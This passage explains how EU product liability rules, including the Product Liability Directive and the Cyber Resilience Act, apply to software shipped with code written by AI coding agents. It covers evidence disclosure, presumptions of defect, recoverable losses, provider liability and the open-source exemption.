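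If a customer presents a plausible claim for compensation under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test records and session logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the customer suffered, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help the customer's claim.

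A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may limit this defense. The defense would rarely help a company that skipped an available test, because the test could have revealed the defect.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A double charge is a purely financial loss, so the shop's customers would have to rely on their contract or on payment law to recover it. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under the directive even if European law had applied, because companies can't claim and the lost records were business data. For losses like these, the contract between the company and its supplier usually matters more than either law.

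It is less clear when the provider of a coding agent would share liability with the company that shipped the code. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the product. A package that the company builds into its product is plainly a component. An agent that wrote part of the code and then played no further role is harder to classify, and no court has yet applied the new rules. Even if a court held the provider liable, the injured customer could still claim the full amount from the company. The company would then have to recover what it could from the provider, and its contract with the provider can't reduce what it owes the customer.

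The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply without any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in the product. If a developer merges an agent's change into a hobby project and a company ships that change in its product, the company is therefore liable for the harm the change causes, even though the developer may not be.
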